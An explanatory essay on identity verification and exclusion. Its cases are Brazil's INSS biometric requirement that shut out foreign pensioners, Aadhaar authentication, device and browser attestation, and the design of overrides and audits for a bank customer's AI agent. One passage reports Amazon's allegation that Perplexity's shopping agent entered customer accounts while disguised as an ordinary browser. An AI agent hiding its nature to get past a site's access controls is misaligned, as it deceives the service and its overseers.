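Missing documents are a common problem. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) cites a World Bank estimate that a billion people have no official proof of identity. In Santo André, Brazil, people at a legal aid event for the homeless said they could not join the welfare and pension registers because they did not know their dates of birth (*Correio Jurídico*, Correio da Manhã, 2026).

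An override can fail for the same reason as the check it replaces. The one-time code in Jharkhand's ration shops was meant to help people whose fingerprints did not scan, but Muralidharan and colleagues point out that few of them had a working phone number correctly linked to their Aadhaar record.

Disabled users face a conflict between security and access. Suppose the joiner lost her sight and relied on her agent to read invoices and fill in forms. The bank's safest confirmation bypasses the agent, but she may not be able to read the screen without it. The bank would need an accessible channel of its own, such as an app that works with a separate screen reader or a phone call to a number it already has on file.

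### Brazil's foreign residents

The Brazilian case began with a fraud in which pensioners lost money to deductions they had never authorized. On 7 May 2025 the pension agency, the INSS, blocked all beneficiaries from taking out new payroll loans, whose instalments it deducts directly from their pensions. Nine days later it decided that only a biometric check could lift the block, according to a timeline published by Brazil's Senate. The pensioner scans their face in the agency's app, which compares the scan with the electoral court's database.

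Foreigners cannot vote in Brazil, so they are not in that database. The Federal Police hold their biometrics for residence permits, but the INSS had not connected its app to those records. Brazil's federal prosecution service, the Ministério Público Federal, quotes two foreign pensioners who complained. The INSS told one to register with the electoral court, which she could not do. She went to its office many times, and helpline staff finally told her to wait in case a procedure for foreigners appeared. The other had been a victim of the improper deductions. When she filed a formal complaint, she was told to follow the steps for Brazilians.

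Both complaints concerned loans, not pension payments, but the loss could still be large. In April 2026, payroll loans cost 23.9% a year on average, against 63% for other personal credit, according to Souza and Cockell (2026) in *Jornal do Aposentado*. On a debt of R$1,000, the difference is about R$390 a year.

In June 2026 the prosecutors recommended that, within 30 days, INSS offices begin checking foreigners' physical documents. They also wanted the agency to connect its app to the Federal Police's records within about six months and to explain the new routes in four languages, including Haitian Creole. The INSS had acknowledged that no manual route existed, but argued that creating one immediately would bypass fraud controls. The prosecutors agreed that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but did not accept that it justified leaving one group with no way to pass. A 2026 law already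 allowed the agency to accept a qualified electronic signature or multi-factor authentication instead of biometrics.

According to the amended text of INSS (2022), the agency abolished in-person unlocking at its offices in September 2025. The same amendment said that people with no biometrics in government databases could use their government login and bank account details instead. But these pensioners could not use that route. In 2026 the INSS told the prosecutors that digital unlocking still depended exclusively on the electoral database, and that it did not know how far work on alternatives had got.

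The agency had received an earlier warning about a related benefit. IBDP's *Ofício 161/2025* (2025), a letter from an institute of social security lawyers, reported that foreigners applying for a benefit for poor elderly and disabled people were stuck because their migrant registration did not connect to the biometric check. It also noted that the INSS had granted 10,643 such benefits without the check and then ordered them suspended until it was complete.

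The problem affected many Brazilians too. Souza and Cockell report the ministry's estimate that about 25% of beneficiaries had no biometrics in the electoral database. New payroll lending in the first four months of 2026 was 33% lower than a year earlier, although heavy debt among older people also contributed. In a statement held in Senado Federal records, an INSS unit said it knew of no security failures in the face check and that complaints were mainly about its limited reach. By this account, the check wrongly rejected a great many people, with few known wrongful acceptances.

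### Depending on a single source of evidence

The electoral court built its database to register voters, so who is missing from it depends on the voting rules. The database can also close to new entries for months, which shuts out even Brazilians who are willing to enrol. In July 2026 prosecutors asked the INSS to suspend its biometric requirement for benefits while voter registration was closed, according to Meio News' *MPF recomenda que o INSS suspenda temporariamente a exigência de cadastro biométrico* (2026).

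A second database helps only if it covers people the first one misses. Suppose one database lacks 25% of customers and another lacks 20%. If the gaps are unrelated, only 5% of customers are missing from both. If everyone missing from the second is also missing from the first, 20% are missing from both. Driving licence records would have done little to help the complainant who wrote that many immigrants neither vote nor drive, but the Federal Police's records would have covered her.

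Exempting people from a check is different from giving them another way to pass it. According to Itabira Online, a local news site, the INSS exempted several groups from the check for new benefit claims: people over 80, people too ill to travel, refugees, residents abroad and communities that its staff reach by boat. An exemption works if the agency then pays the benefit, but not if another service still requires the result of the check, which one of the foreign pensioners complained about. A bank that exempts a customer from scanning her face must also make sure that its payment server does not wait for a scan.

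### Phones and browsers without approval

Phone apps already use remote attestation to decide which devices to trust. Google's Play Integrity service gives an app a signed report on whether the phone runs a version of Android that Google has certified. A bank can refuse to serve a phone that fails this check.

The security case for the check is strong. If a phone's owner has removed its normal restrictions, malware may be able to read other apps' data or change a payment before the customer sees it. The check would also force a fraudster who simulates thousands of customers on one server to buy real phones or find a way around it, and it costs a bank very little.

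But the check depends on Google's approval as well as the phone's security. GrapheneOS, an independent, security-focused version of Android, fails the standard test because Google has not certified it, while a certified phone that has missed years of security updates can pass. Criminals can also use leaked keys to make an altered phone look certified. GrapheneOS's developers recommend that apps use Android's hardware attestation directly, which can also identify their system. This keeps most of the security benefit, but each bank has to choose to accept GrapheneOS's keys.

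In 2023 Google engineers proposed a similar check for the web, called Web Environment Integrity. A website would ask the browser for a signed token, and an attester, such as the maker of the device's operating system, would vouch for the device and its software. Sites could use this to detect bots, fake advertising clicks and cheating in games. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, opposed the proposal. Critics feared that sites would admit only software from a few large companies and shut out new browsers and assistive tools.

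As a safeguard, the engineers had suggested that browsers withhold the token on a small random share of visits so that no site could require one. Critics doubted that this safeguard would last, and it would have made the check less useful to sites that needed an answer every time. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower tool for media embedded in Android apps. Apple had released a comparable system a year earlier with much less protest. Its tokens hide which device is visiting, but only Apple devices can get them, so a site still needs another route for everyone else.

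Similar arguments now concern AI agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the customer's permissions. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing when software is using an account, but it also sells a shopping assistant, so it would be judging a competitor. Cloudflare's power to decide which agents count as "signed agents" also raises concern about one company's influence, though anyone can publish keys under the underlying protocol.

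In August 2025, Google announced that certified Android phones would install apps only from developers who had verified their identity, starting in four countries in September 2026. After objections, it promised a way for experienced users who accept the risk to install apps from unverified developers, and a limited account for students and hobbyists.

A bank has a better reason than most websites to ask about an agent's software, because it may have to refund stolen money. It can still admit agents without approval. The joiner's bank could let an unattested agent pay her listed suppliers up to €200 a week and set a higher limit for an attested one. It should publish the security properties it requires, so that someone who runs an open model at home can try to meet them without joining a large company's platform.

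### What each alternative costs and reveals

The ratings below follow from how each route works and are not measurements.

| Route | Cost | Fraud risk | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | High for each case | Moderate: forged documents or a persuasive caller may succeed | Documents and personal circumstances |
| Trusted voucher | Moderate: the bank must approve and audit vouchers | Moderate to high: a voucher may be careless or bribed | Little to the bank, more to the voucher |
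| Nominated delegate | Low after enrolment | Moderate: the delegate may abuse the power | Who the delegate is, and that the user needs one |
| Deposit or lower limits | Low for the bank, but the user pays or does without | Fraud continues, with smaller losses | Almost nothing |
| Credential that proves one fact | High to set up, low for each use | Low for forgery; people can still lend or lose it | Only that fact, if nobody can link its uses |

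A human reviewer can handle cases nobody foresaw, such as a customer who does not know her date of birth. Customers should not be penalized when no reviewer is available. In Brazil, the public defenders' office reached an agreement that lets people who live alone keep two welfare benefits when a required home interview cannot take place (Correio da Manhã).

Vouching has worked in Andhra Pradesh, where trusted local officials could confirm a payment when the fingerprint check failed. The joiner's accountant could vouch for her in the same way, provided that the bank limits how many customers one accountant may vouch for and rechecks some of them. A customer with no accountant might ask a charity or a library to vouch for them, but these would need funding to do so.

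A delegate suits someone who needs regular help, but the delegate's power needs limits. FIEC (2026), a legal briefing from a Brazilian industry federation, reports that since June a representative has been able to request an electronic power of attorney from their own government account, which helps a pensioner who cannot manage the app. But in July 2025 the INSS removed the rule that let guardians authorize loans for people without legal capacity. That prevents one kind of abuse but also stops an honest guardian from borrowing for someone's care. A bank could let a delegate pause the joiner's agent or renew its existing mandate, but not widen that mandate.

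Lower limits are the most private option because the user doesn't have to prove anything more. A deposit can work for an unknown agent that wants to trade on the timber merchant's website. If the agent can run up unpaid orders of at most €200 a week and the merchant notices within two weeks, a €400 deposit covers the loss. But it excludes anyone who can't spare €400, so the merchant should also offer a lower limit with no deposit.

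A credential that proves one fact can use selective disclosure, which works as follows:

1. The issuer, such as a government office, attaches a secret random number to each fact about a person.
2. It calculates a digital fingerprint of each fact with its number, then signs the list of fingerprints.
3. The holder shows a website the signed list, one fact and that fact's number.
4. The website recalculates the fingerprint and finds it in the list. It learns nothing about the other facts.

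The signature is the same each time, so two websites that compare records can tell they have the same visitor. The issuer can prevent this by supplying many single-use copies of the credential. Alternatively, the holder can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they have a valid signature without revealing it. The merchant could then learn that a real adult is behind an agent without learning who that person is. To limit the lending of credentials, each one could produce a fixed pseudonym per website, which the site could block after fraud.

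These credentials help less at the joiner's bank, which has to know whose account it is. They also don't help people the issuer cannot enrol. For example, a private credential based on Brazil's electoral database would still have excluded foreign residents.

### Keeping the override from becoming the easiest way in

Because passing any one route is enough, each added route helps legitimate users but also gives impostors another way in. If the standard check accepts 0.1% of impostors and the override accepts 5%, an impostor who can choose between them has at least a 5% chance of being accepted. Making the standard check stricter would then achieve almost nothing, so the bank should limit what a user can do after an override.

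Suppose that 2% of the people who pass through the override are impostors, that each can steal up to *M* before the bank notices, and that each legitimate user avoids €50 of harm. Ignoring the cost of running it, the override does more good than harm if

0.98 × €50 > 0.02 × *M*,

which means that *M* must be below €2,450. If thieves discover the route and their share rises to 10%, the limit falls to €450. The bank therefore has to keep measuring that share.

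In August 2026 the INSS extended its alternative to biometrics, a government login plus bank details, to loan authorization. InfoMoney's *INSS libera consignado sem biometria* (2026) describes the change as raising concerns about fraud. A relative or a scammer may know both the password and the account number. The INSS rules provide some protection, because a loan proposal lapses if the pensioner does not authorize it within five days, and any change of bank details again blocks new loans against the benefit. But since August 2024 pensioners have been able to lift that block at any time, without the 60-day wait previously required. Now that bank details can serve as proof of identity, some delay after changing them would make sense.

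The joiner's bank could apply these controls to its own override:

- It tells her about every use through contact details that it held before the request, and gives her a day to object before restoring anything except ordinary payments to listed suppliers.
- An override restores the old mandate under a lower limit. It cannot add a payee, raise the limit or attach a new passkey to her account.
- The employee who collects the evidence cannot approve the override. The bank records both names and looks into any employee who approves far more cases than colleagues do.
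- Auditors recheck a random sample of approvals, and testers pose as impostors.
- Auditors also recheck refusals. If only approvals can get employees into trouble, they will refuse too many people.

Auditing a small random sample of overrides can reveal serious fraud. If 3% of 1,000 overrides were fraudulent and auditors checked 100 at random, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of including at least one fraudulent case, though they would still have to recognise it. A monthly cap on overrides would be a poor control, because honest people who applied after it was reached would be refused however good their evidence.

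### Measuring who is shut out

A bank's log shows that a check failed, but not whether it should have failed. Muralidharan and colleagues similarly argue that administrative records on welfare have to be compared with independent evidence of what people received. They recommend measuring claimants' experience in real time, which HMRC did not do when it stopped some families' child benefit.

The bank can start by following up a random sample of failures. Suppose 1,600 of 10,000 customers fail a confirmation, and investigators try to trace a random sample of 400 of them. They find that 300 were legitimate and 40 were not, and they cannot reach the other 60. The legitimate share of the sample is between 75% and 90%, depending on how many of those 60 were legitimate. The bank should publish that range, which implies 1,200 to 1,440 wrongful rejections among all 1,600 failures, before allowing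 for sampling error.

This sample misses people who never finished enrolling or who gave up their agent to avoid the checks. An outside organisation could survey them online, by post and in person, and ask what stopped them. Muralidharan and colleagues want India's representative household surveys to include questions about Aadhaar. A similar question about agents would reach people who aren't customers of any participating bank. The survey also has to cover how people managed before the check, since some would have had trouble with the old system too.

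The bank should report wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances separately for each group. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of most customers but every member of a group that makes up 1% of the total, the overall rate is still only about 2%. The bank should sample small groups at a higher rate than other customers. It can estimate wrongful acceptances by auditing a random sample of passes and having testers impersonate customers, although neither method will find every kind of fraud. It should ask about disability or immigration status in a voluntary survey, kept separate from account records, so that measuring exclusion does not create a new list of vulnerable people.

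The easiest pilot is to count who has the required evidence. Before May 2025, the INSS could have compared its rolls with the electoral database and found the beneficiaries missing from it without blocking anyone. The joiner's bank can likewise count how many customers have a passkey, a second contact route and an agent that can produce the required attestation.

The bank can then run the automatic checks without enforcing them, record which agents would have failed, and contact a sample of their principals. Thieves will not adapt to a check that stops nothing, so this stage measures wrongful rejections better than fraud. Next, the bank could enforce the check for a randomly chosen group and compare that group's losses, missed payments and closed agents with everyone else's. Before the pilot begins, the bank should set the rate of wrongful rejection, overall and for each group, at which it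 will stop the pilot. People who failed the standard check should also try the override during the pilot, to confirm it works for them before the bank blocks anyone.
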